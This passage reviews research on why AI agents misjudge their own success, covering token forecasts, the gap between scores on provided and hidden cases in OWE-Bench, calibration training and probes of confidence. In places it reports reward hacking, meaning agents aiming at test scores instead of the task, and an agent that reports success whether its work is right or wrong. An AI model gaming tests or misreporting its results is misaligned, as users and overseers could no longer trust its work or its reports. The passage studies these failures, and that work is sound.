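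Agents may not know that providers count the whole conversation as input on every call, which could explain much of the error in their token forecasts. If each of 20 calls adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation, the agent handles 100,000 tokens of text. But the first 5,000 are counted 20 times, the next 5,000 are counted 19 times, and so on, for a total of 1.05 million. An agent that counted each piece of text once would forecast about a tenth of the true figure. The example is realistic for GPT-5.4, which made about 20 calls per software task in Ouyang and colleagues' tests, where input made up 99% of its tokens. Repeated counting can't explain why Bai and colleagues' models also underestimated output, which isn't counted repeatedly.

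Resending also increases the number of tokens that rework adds. In the 20-step example, the 1.5 extra steps add about 15% to the token count instead of 7.5%. If rework doubled the number of steps from 10 to 20, it would nearly quadruple the count. Bai and colleagues found that runs of a task that used more tokens involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. But the longest of four runs, measured in tokens, typically used only about twice as many as the shortest. If agents forecast a run in which little goes wrong, their forecasts should be close to the shortest run, and a fivefold underestimate would be too large to explain this way.

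Agents may also include rework in their forecasts but allow too little for it. Bai and colleagues prompted models to consider debugging and gave them a worked example in which nearly half of all tokens went to debugging and repeated coding. The models still forecast too few tokens, so they had not simply overlooked rework.

The best evidence for omitted rework comes from *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), because neither the resending of text nor the model's speed can explain its results. The researchers recorded complete runs by five models in four environments, then showed each model its own run up to a given step and asked how much more it would need. In three environments, the models forecast tokens. The researchers counted only new tokens at each step and showed the models how many they had used so far. In the fourth, a simulated warehouse, the models forecast spending, time and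 storage. Forecasts were more often too low than too high in all 20 combinations of model and environment.

Even so, slips may not be the main cause. An agent with a hopeless plan will also expect to finish soon. In failed runs, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. In one environment, where agents searched for answers to questions, three of the models averaged only about two steps per run. Such short runs leave little room for rework, so those models may instead have underestimated how much they would write.

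### Four forecasts for the same task

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking one agent to forecast its steps, minutes, new tokens and total tokens for the same tasks. Each explanation, if it alone were true, should produce the following forecast errors.

| Cause of the error | Steps | Minutes | New tokens | Total tokens, with resent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times learned from human work | about right | too many | about right | about right |
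| No sense of own speed | about right | too many or too few | about right | about right |
| Ignorance of how tokens are counted | about right | about right | about right | too few |
| Omitted rework | too few | too few | too few | too few, by a larger factor |

The number of steps is the most useful of the four because it does not depend on speed or counting rules. If agents leave out rework, their step forecasts should be accurate for runs without errors and too low for runs with many repairs. Sorting the repairs by cause would show whether the agents had failed to allow for slips or had overrated their plans.

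The first two causes are harder to tell apart, but they can be tested using models that some providers offer at different speeds. If an agent's forecasts are wrong only because it doesn't know its speed, telling it the speed beforehand should correct them. If the forecasts still stay close to a fixed fraction of the time a person would need, the agent is more likely basing them on how long the work takes people.

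## Engineering work scored on cases the agent never saw

Most of the forecasts so far were about tasks with a single test at the end. Engineers often have to judge how a design that works on the examples they have tried will do on others. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) examined how well agents make this judgement. Experts in software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing wrote its 26 tasks, which have time limits of 4 to 18 hours. In one task, the agent designs a model aircraft, and in another it works out where a series of earthquakes began. Fourteen models, including some of the most capable of November 2026, attempted every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 runs.

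### Scores and the deployment gap

Each task comes with some cases on which the agent can try out its work. The grader then scores the finished product on hidden cases, which the agent never sees but which an engineer would expect from the task description. Some tasks reward speed and others cost or accuracy, so Cole and colleagues convert the results to a common scale. If $r$ is the reward on a task, $b$ is the reward of a baseline solution and 1 is the highest reward, the normalised score is

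$$100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{r-b}{1-b}\right).$$

The baseline for the aircraft task is 0.227, so a reward of 0.5 becomes a score of 35. The highest reward corresponds to an exact answer on some tasks and to an estimate of the best attainable result on others. A score of 50 means that the work got halfway from the baseline to the highest reward. The forecasts on this benchmark are therefore predicted scores rather than probabilities of success.

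Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest average score, 54.6, with a margin of error of 8.4 points, according to the *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard from Mercor, the company that created the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra is second with 44.2, and the weakest model scores about 1.

Cole and colleagues also scored the finished work on the provided cases, using the same formula, and call the result the development score. The deployment gap is the development score minus the hidden score. They could measure it on 21 of the tasks, and it averaged 17.6 points (95% confidence interval 16.0 to 19.3). One task asks for a program that turns engineering drawings into three-dimensional models. Gemini 4 Argon's best attempt rebuilt two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds.

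The gap varies widely between tasks. The median is only 10.3 points, and just over half of the total comes from three tasks on which development scores exceeded hidden scores by 54 to 70 points. Three other tasks, including one in which the agent trains a language model to solve chess puzzles, showed almost no gap.

An agent may score lower on hidden cases because they are harder. If it knew this, it could still forecast its hidden score correctly, so a gap between its visible and hidden scores doesn't by itself show that it misjudged its work.

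### Forecasts from the log of a finished run

Cole and colleagues gave each model the task instructions and the log of one of its own finished runs. In a single call without tools, the model forecast the hidden reward and the development reward. For the hidden reward, it gave a median and an interval meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. In the prompt, the researchers pointed out the contrast between provided and hidden cases and asked for the main risk. If this affected the forecasts, it should have lowered them.

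These estimates came after the work was done, like those that Kaddour and colleagues collected for finished patches, so no later mistake could affect the outcome. Here, though, the forecaster could also read how the work had gone.

All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average (95% confidence interval 18 to 25). Beam 1.0 overestimated the least, by 13 points, and Argon the most, by 40. Beam's smaller overestimate doesn't show that its forecasts were more cautious, because its average score on the whole benchmark is only about 3.

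Some of the 21-point gap could arise even with good forecasts, because the models gave medians and Cole and colleagues compared the average of those medians with the average score. Among the software runs, 15% passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones. Suppose an agent knows its work has an 85% chance of scoring 50 and a 15% chance of scoring zero. Its median forecast would be 50 but its average score would be 42.5, so it would appear overconfident by 7.5 points.

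The intervals do not have this problem, because an agent that knew those odds would give an interval reaching down to zero. If the models' intervals had been accurate, and equally likely to miss on either side, about 10% of hidden scores would have fallen below them. Instead, 44% fell below, only 55% fell inside, and hardly any fell above.

Language models often give intervals that are too narrow, even on tasks that involve no long plan. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) asked models for rough numerical estimates and found that their intervals tended to contain the answer much less often than intended, even when the models aimed for higher confidence. In *CausalDS* (2026), where agents estimated causal effects from data, GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true value only 46% of the time. Intervals that are only too narrow should miss on both sides, but almost all the misses on OWE-Bench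 were on one side, so the forecasts were also too high.

### How much of the gap the agents expected

The models' forecasts were only 5.5 points lower for the hidden cases (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 6.3), less than a third of the actual performance gap.

Before reading any forecasts, Cole and colleagues set two conditions for supporting the claim that agents cannot tell whether their work will hold up. Forecasts had to exceed hidden scores, and agents had to expect less than half of the gap between their scores on the provided and hidden cases where that gap was largest. The first condition was met. Whether the second was met depends on how the provided cases differ from the hidden ones. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

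| Provided cases | Tasks | Actual gap | Share the agents expected | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 points | about a fifth | about 2 points |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 points | 55% | about 11.5 points |
| Different by design | 8 | 23.8 points | 27% | about 6.4 points |

The condition therefore held for tasks whose cases differed by design and narrowly failed for tasks whose cases came with answers. The second group has only four tasks, so one unusual task could have decided the result. Agents may also anticipate trouble more easily when they know they have been tuning a program to known answers.

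Two tasks contribute most of the gap in the last row. One is to develop a way to detect faulty bearings in machines the agent has no data from, and the other is to write a program that fills in cloud-covered parts of satellite images in new regions. The agents expected the change to lower their scores by 15 to 18 points, but the scores fell by 67 to 70. They forecast hidden scores of 75 to 82, and the actual averages were 24 and 33. Without these two tasks, the average gap in the row falls to 9.0 points, of which the agents expected roughly a third, so the condition would still have held.

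### Missed slips or unforeseen conditions

A forecast of the hidden score can be too high because the agent overrates its work on the provided cases, or because it underestimates the drop from those cases to the hidden ones. If $D$ and $H$ are the development and hidden scores, and $\hat D$ and $\hat H$ are the forecasts of them, then

$$\hat H - H = (\hat D - D) + \big[(D - H) - (\hat D - \hat H)\big].$$

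On average the left side is 21 points. The bracket is the actual gap minus the expected gap, or $17.6 - 5.5$, which is about 12. The remaining 9 points must come from overestimated development scores. (Cole and colleagues do not publish this breakdown. It is approximate, because some runs lack a forecast.)

Slips that the agent overlooked could explain much of the 9 points. A program with a mistyped formula usually does worse on the provided cases too, so a forecaster that missed the error would overestimate the program's scores on both the provided and the unseen cases. Missing it would be unsurprising, since even the best of the language models that Rahman and colleagues tested as judges located the first mistake in only 26.8% of software engineering runs, and the judges did worse on longer runs.

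The other 12 points are harder to attribute to slips. On 14 of the 21 tasks, the agents' forecasts of their development scores were within 5 points of the actual scores on average. These forecasts already accounted for the effect of any slips on the provided cases, perhaps because the log contained a measured score. But on these tasks the agents expected a gap of 7 points, and the actual gap was 20. The difference is large, though the exact figures should be treated with some caution because Cole and colleagues chose the 14 tasks after seeing the results.

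Unforeseen conditions are the better explanation here. The hidden cases contain something that the provided ones do not, such as a larger input or an unfamiliar kind of part, and the agent doesn't allow for it in its work or its forecast. In Reason's terms, this is a mistake in the plan rather than a slip in execution. The agent may have built exactly what it meant to, and flawless execution would not have prevented the failure.

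A slip can still look like an unforeseen condition. An agent designing concrete buildings might mistype a rule that applies only above ten storeys, when all the buildings it was given are shorter. The error would not show up in development scores but would add to the deployment gap. Measuring how common this is would require comparing each failure on the unseen cases with what the agent had intended.

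Cole and colleagues come fairly close to answering this question in their analyses of failed runs. For each of the seven tasks where development scores were the poorest guide for choosing among attempts, they examined all eight runs by one model and divided the lost points among causes. On five tasks, the main cause was that the agent had not tested its work on cases like the hidden ones. Claude Opus 5.5, compressing a stream of database changes into a short script, stress-tested only patterns that its rules already handled. GPT-6.1 Sol, speeding up an interpreter (software that runs programs in a given language), built shortcuts for individual practice programs and measured the interpreter's speed only on those programs. On the satellite task, Opus saw its network do worse on a new region but kept it anyway, so lack of foresight was not the problem there. Because the analyses cover only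 one model per task, they show how runs failed but not how often each failure occurs.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from a written requirement. The builder could test its product on two example cases, and the researchers then scored it on six others, which also tested parts of the written requirement that the examples didn't cover. When builders started from nothing, the runs that ended development with a score of 90 or more on the examples averaged 9.9 on the six held-out cases. Selecting runs for high scores on just two cases exaggerates the drop, because some of them were lucky. Even so, a careful reader of the requirement could have foreseen many of the conditions on which the agents failed.

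### Why naming the risk did not help

Agents also seem to know in general terms that their work might not carry over to cases they haven't seen. Claude Opus 5.5 read the logs of all the runs, without seeing the hidden scores, and noted whether the agent had mentioned this risk. The agent had done so in about half the runs, but the forecasts in those runs were as far above the hidden scores as in the other runs.

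This comparison was not planned in advance, and it does not prove that the agents ignored the risk. Agents may name the risk more often when it is greater. If the hidden score and the forecast were both 10 points lower when an agent named the risk, the overestimate would be unchanged even though the agent had adjusted correctly for the added danger. But the prompt had asked every forecaster to name the main risk, and the forecasts were still 21 points too high. A general warning seems to help little when an agent does not know which conditions will cause trouble or how much they will lower its score.

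The audit also looked for estimates that agents had made during the work, and found one in 89% of the runs. Where an agent had not stated what score it expected, the audit used the last result of the agent's own checks or its last measured development score. On average, the estimates exceeded the hidden score by 25 points. When the agent knew its development score, the estimate was 18.5 points too high, close to the 20.4-point gap between development and hidden scores on those tasks. Agents may have expected the hidden cases to go like the provided ones, but some of the estimates are measurements on the provided cases, which would show the full gap whatever the agent believed.

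Cole and colleagues tested whether more checking would help agents catch errors they might have missed through carelessness. They took finished work by Opus and Sol on two tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's functions in memory, and gave new runs of the same models one more hour to improve it. Half of the runs received a neutral instruction. The other half were told to compare every change with the existing version on the provided cases and keep the original if nothing did better. Agents given the second instruction resubmitted the work unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the neutral instruction, but they scored no better on the hidden cases (a difference of −0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.8 to 1.7). In 80 of the 92 runs that made the work worse, the score on the provided cases had held steady or risen. Agents could check repeatedly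 and still miss the problem because their checks used the same limited cases.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in an agent that operated business management software. A wrong field name produced an error message, but a poor decision or a breach of company policy usually did not. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong.

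### Were the agents gaming the tests?

An agent that deliberately wrote its program to fit the visible tests would also do worse on hidden ones. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) use the gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests to measure this behavior, which they call reward hacking: pursuing the score at the expense of the user's goal. Their visible tests exercise a program's features one at a time, and their hidden tests combine the same features. They argue that an honest solution should pass both.

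That reading fits only a small share of the OWE-Bench runs. Cole and colleagues checked all 2,912 and found actions clearly aimed at the score instead of the engineering in 38 (1.3%). Many more agents may have fitted their work too closely to the provided cases without intending to game the score. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that rewarding models during training for passing visible tests could teach this habit.

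Argon is the most likely candidate. It tried to exploit the scoring most often, in 5.3% of its runs, and its development scores were 35 points above its hidden ones, about twice the median gap for the other models. But gaming alone would not make its forecasts too high, because an agent that detected it had only fitted the examples, and reported this accurately, would forecast a low hidden score. Argon's forecasts overshot more than any other model's, so it either did not detect the problem or did not report it.

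### Comparison with the best of eight runs

If agents forecast as if nothing would go wrong, their forecasts should be closer to their best-of-k result than to a typical one. Cole and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their published averages allow a rough one. The first two figures in the table are theirs, and the other three come from adding the average gaps and overestimates to the first figure.

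| Average over 21 tasks and fourteen models | Points |
|---|---|
| Hidden score of a typical run | 25.8 |
| Hidden score of the best of eight runs | 38.0 |
| Development score of a typical run | about 43 |
| Agents' forecast of the hidden score | about 47 |
| Agents' forecast of the development score | about 52 |

The average forecast is 21 points above a typical run and 9 points above the best of eight. This fits the expected pattern, but so would almost any large overestimate. Even the low end of the average forecast's confidence interval, about 44, is well above the best-of-eight score of 38.0, so the agents were not literally predicting their best run.

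Among the actual results, the development score of a typical run is closest to the forecasts. The forecasts therefore look more like predictions that the hidden cases will resemble the provided ones than predictions of a run without slips. But the comparison cannot rule out that the agents were predicting flawless runs. In work lasting many hours, all eight runs might contain serious slips, and a flawless run could then score far above the best of them. The comparison also pools all the models, and Cole and colleagues give separate overestimates only for Beam and Argon, which is not enough to check whether the pattern holds for each model.

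### Forecasts as a way to choose among attempts

The forecasts were still useful for ranking attempts. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight has an expected gain of roughly 5 points over a random pick, which is 41% of the gain from a perfect pick (about 12 points). Picking by development score achieves 50% of that gain on the same attempts. The usefulness of the forecasts here does not contradict the low AUROCs in Kaddour and colleagues' study, which compared patches for different tasks.

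Agents also chose well within a run. Their last submission, which is the one that counts, scored on average less than 2 points below their best submission in that run.

Ranking attempts by development score works less well where the hidden cases test something new. On the bearing task, every attempt had a perfect development score, so the scores could not separate good attempts from bad ones. Across the 21 tasks, the more the development scores overstated the hidden scores, the less a user gained by using them to choose an attempt (rank correlation −0.81).

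Subtracting 21 points from every forecast would remove the average error but would be a poor correction for individual tasks. The chess-puzzle and database-compression tasks both provide cases drawn the same way as the hidden ones, yet the deployment gap is 0.1 points for chess puzzles and 54.3 for database compression.

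## Training agents to predict their own failures

An agent can overestimate its chance of success because it has no information about how often it fails, or because its forecast doesn't reflect information in the model's internal state. Either problem could lead an agent to forecast as if it would execute flawlessly. The main alternative explanation is a tendency to give high numbers, which a model could acquire in training and which would depend little on its plans or mistakes.

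### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Hathidara trained an agent to forecast its own failures. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a home. At each step $t$, it chose an action and stated its confidence $c_t$ that the whole attempt would succeed. The target was $c_t \approx P(Y=1 \mid h_t)$, the probability of success at that step, accounting for mistakes the agent might still make.

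After each attempt, every step earned a reward for its stated confidence. The main part of the reward was

$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Stating 80% in an attempt that fails earns 0.36, and stating 20% earns 0.96. Like the Brier score, this reward is best on average when the agent states its true chance of success. Smaller terms rewarded the correct format and either moderate or varied confidence.

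In each of 120 rounds, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task by calculating an advantage for every step,

$$A = (Y-\bar Y)+(r-\bar r),$$

where the bars stand for averages over the six attempts. A positive advantage makes the step's action and its stated number more likely in future, so the agent learns to act and to forecast at the same time.

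Hathidara tried four versions of the reward and tested each on 128 new tasks. The agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent still completed about 20% of its attempts, so the improvement in its forecasts did not come from doing the tasks better.

Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and low forecasts were nearly always right. In the first three steps of each attempt, where about 20% of steps belonged to successful attempts, the Brier score improved from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157. A constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.16. Two of the four versions became underconfident in these early steps, with average forecasts of 10%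 and 11%.

The trained forecasts carried some extra information. Of the tenth of early steps where the agent was most confident, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training, and 56% to 66% did after training. The figure was 47% for a control agent that Hathidara rewarded for completing tasks and for the format of its forecasts, but not for their accuracy.

Training agents to predict their own failures can't show why their original forecasts were too high. Suppose three agents each state 90% when their true chance of success is 49%. One ignores the slips it will make, one overrates its plans, and one says 90% about everything. Each has an expected reward of 0.58 and could raise it to 0.75 by stating 49%. Since all three would earn more by making the same change, better forecasts after training aren't evidence for any of the three explanations.

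Before training, the agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of every task in a check on 64 tasks with the randomness in its output switched off. An agent estimating its chance of success under flawless execution should give different numbers for tasks with better and worse plans. This agent seems to have used a default number instead, though not a very high one. The larger models' forecasts in the coding studies varied between tasks, so this result may not apply to them.

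### Foresight, difficulty and depth

An agent's stated confidence at a given step can predict success because it reflects how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how early the step comes in the run. Step number is itself a predictor because failed attempts tend to be longer. If successful attempts take 7 steps and failed ones take 30, every step after the seventh belongs to a failure, so an agent that lowered its confidence by one point per step would seem to foresee its failures. In the untrained agent's runs, step number alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, compared with 0.74 for the agent's stated confidence.

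Hathidara separated these influences by restricting which steps the AUROC compares.

| Steps compared | What can raise the AUROC | Untrained | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two, from the first three steps | Difficulty and progress | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| First three steps, using each task's average confidence | Difficulty only | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| First three steps, same task | Progress | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
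| Same task and same step number, whole run | Progress only | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |
| First step only | Difficulty and choice of first action | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |

Comparing only the first three steps removes nearly all the influence of depth. The agent became better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, from the first step, before it had seen the result of any action. It did not become detectably better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. No version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance for this ability, although only 15 to 20 tasks per version had both successful and failed attempts.

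An agent that had learned to allow for slips might produce the same pattern. If slips are random, nobody can know at the start which of six attempts will contain one, so even a perfect forecaster would give all six the same forecast. It would forecast lower success on tasks with more chances to slip. But an agent that had only learned which kinds of task it can't do would also forecast lower success on those tasks. To distinguish the two, Hathidara would have needed to vary the number of steps separately from the difficulty of planning.

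Training also worked to some extent in other environments. With a version that used recorded runs, AUROC over all steps rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop (a simulated online shop). Some of this again reflects depth, since step number and output length alone did better than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. After adjustment for both, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained confidence was near chance.

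Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment, so these results show that the method works in more than one environment. They don't show that an agent trained to forecast household tasks can also forecast games. When Hathidara repeated the live training in TextWorld, the agent became slightly better at predicting, in the first three steps, which attempts at the same task would succeed. But the control agent did about as well, so the reward for accurate forecasts may not have caused the improvement. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved by 0.03 in ALFWorld, which could be due to chance.

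### Information that the stated number leaves out

The untrained agent's token probabilities predicted its success better than its stated confidence did, so at least part of the problem in this case was that its forecasts left out available information. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy of these probabilities is low when the model strongly favours one token. In the recorded ALFWorld runs, low average entropy predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61, even when Hathidara counted only the steps where the agent gave a number in the right format.

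Researchers can also use a linear probe to look for such information inside a model. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total tends to be higher before correct answers than before wrong ones, the activations contain information about correctness that is easy to extract.

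Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations of six open models after each had read a question but before it began to answer. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and for those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The difference, $w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$, supplied the weights. For a new question with activations $h$, the probe's score is

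$$\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages.

The probe was trained on trivia questions and then tested on trivia, people's birth years, city locations, Olympic medals and simple sums. It predicted correct answers better than the model's own stated confidence in 29 of 30 comparisons. For Mistral 7B on city locations, the probe's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. The probe's scores were especially low when models answered "I don't know", so the signal has some connection with how they respond.

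These models' activations clearly contained information that their stated confidence left out. However, the probe was trained on thousands of graded answers, though about 160 were enough for good results. Some of the information it used was also more about the question than the model. A classifier that saw only the question's text beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models but usually did worse on other subjects.

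Recalling a fact involves no plan and hardly any execution. The study's closest task to an agent's work was a set of multi-step math word problems, and probes trained on trivia did little better than chance on them, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60. The models' stated confidence was no better. Probes did reasonably well when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted and tested them on the same kind of question, so the models may represent their chances on word problems differently from their chances on trivia. The study doesn't show that a model's internal state contains information about how often it will make mistakes while carrying out a task.

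Models can also act on self-knowledge without stating a number. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, models could either answer a hard question or pass it to a teammate. The correlation between choosing to answer and having known the answer in an earlier test was at most 0.32, and some of it may come from surface cues such as question length.

Other information about reliability isn't available in a single run. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared several ways of predicting whether an agent had completed a tool-use task. Asking the model to assess its finished run worked fairly well, but agreement among four runs of the same task was often a better predictor. If a model's slips vary from run to run, seeing only one run gives it no direct evidence of how often they happen, even if it reports honestly on that run.

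### Asking about effort instead

If models have useful information but state their confidence badly, asking them a different question might get a better answer. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including confidence, ability and the effort the task required.

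Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The best rating for each model had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than confidence on average, though choosing the best one after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. Effort was also the least over-optimistic of the three main ratings, if one treats ratings on a ten-point scale as probabilities.

The result fits a habit of giving high numbers, because a model that has learned to sound confident could still rate a task as hard. It also fits forecasts that assume flawless execution. An agent might report high effort for a task with many difficult steps but still give high confidence because its forecast assumes that every step will go well. Consistent with this second explanation, effort was most useful on tasks that required reasoning and less useful on factual recall. However, the tasks were single questions,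 and the pattern could also arise because reasoning offers more opportunities to choose a wrong approach.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had models consider these qualities before deciding whether to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it was right on 35.2% of the questions it answered if it first considered its confidence, and 39.4% if it first considered effort. For GPT-5.2 mini, the two figures were nearly the same, 45.6% and 45.7%. The wording of the question therefore affects some models' forecasts but doesn't reliably fix them.

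### How training can produce high numbers

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which rates replies in place of a human judge. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of replies that differed only in an added confidence score, which was between 0 and 3 in one reply and between 7 and 10 in the other. The reward models consistently preferred the reply with the higher confidence score, whether the reply itself was good or bad.

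This preference could teach a model to state high confidence without changing its beliefs about its plans or execution. Leng and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was more concentrated at the top of the scale after such training. They also report worse calibration, but calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama3-8B, one of their two models, probably because accuracy usually rose.

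The training prompts in those comparisons did not ask for confidence, so the reward model had no stated numbers to score. In another version, some prompts did ask for it, and the resulting model's calibration error was higher than after ordinary training in 9 of 12 comparisons. When this model answered directly, without reasoning first, its confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six sets of questions, about what it would have scored by stating the same number every time.

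Leng and colleagues corrected the bias by scoring each reply without its stated confidence, then rewarding high confidence only if the reply was better than average. This reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.05 on questions about everyday knowledge. AUROC stayed at 0.58, so the correction lowered the model's stated confidence without making it a better guide to which answers were wrong.

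Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also leave it overconfident. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The "new subjects" in the table are six other sets of questions.

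| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, new subjects | Calibration error, new subjects | AUROC, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The results in the middle row look very much like those of a model that always states 100% confidence. At 63.0% accuracy, such a model would have a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same values as in the table. The same holds on the new subjects, where accuracy had hardly changed but the calibration error had risen. This is the clearest example of a model habitually stating high confidence, and it appeared after training that never scored the stated confidence.

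The last row adds a penalty for inaccurate confidence, so the reward becomes $Y-(c-Y)^2$. If the stated confidence $c$ equals the true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p^2$, so there is no benefit in choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong. Without the penalty in training, instructing the model to analyse its uncertainty only reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

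The higher AUROC shows that this model did more than lower all its confidence estimates. It may have learned to report information it already had, or learned something new about its errors. A linear probe on the model trained with the ordinary reward reached an AUROC of only 0.55, which suggests that the information was not easy to extract. But Damani and colleagues applied the probe to the last layer, whereas Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had found the middle layers more informative. Most of the uncertainty in these questions came from missing paragraphs, so the result is weak evidence about slips.

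Later work has looked inside models for the causes of overconfidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the problem as a "readout failure", citing evidence that stated confidence and the internal signal of correctness lie along unrelated directions in a model's activations. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that strengthening 20 features associated with uncertainty in Qwen3-4B made about 94% of its wrongly certain outputs suitably uncertain. All of those cases called for uncertainty, so this figure doesn't show that the model could have identified them itself.

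*Wired for Overconfidence* identified a compact circuit as a cause of inflated confidence. That finding fits two explanations, since the circuit could produce a habit of giving high numbers, or it could be where a model that doesn't account for its own mistakes computes its forecast. A habit could explain why some agents are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, if they give similar numbers for both. GPT-5.2 was underconfident on MarketBench, and the related GPT-5.2-Codex was overconfident on the harder tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, but their average forecasts were only about 7 points apart.
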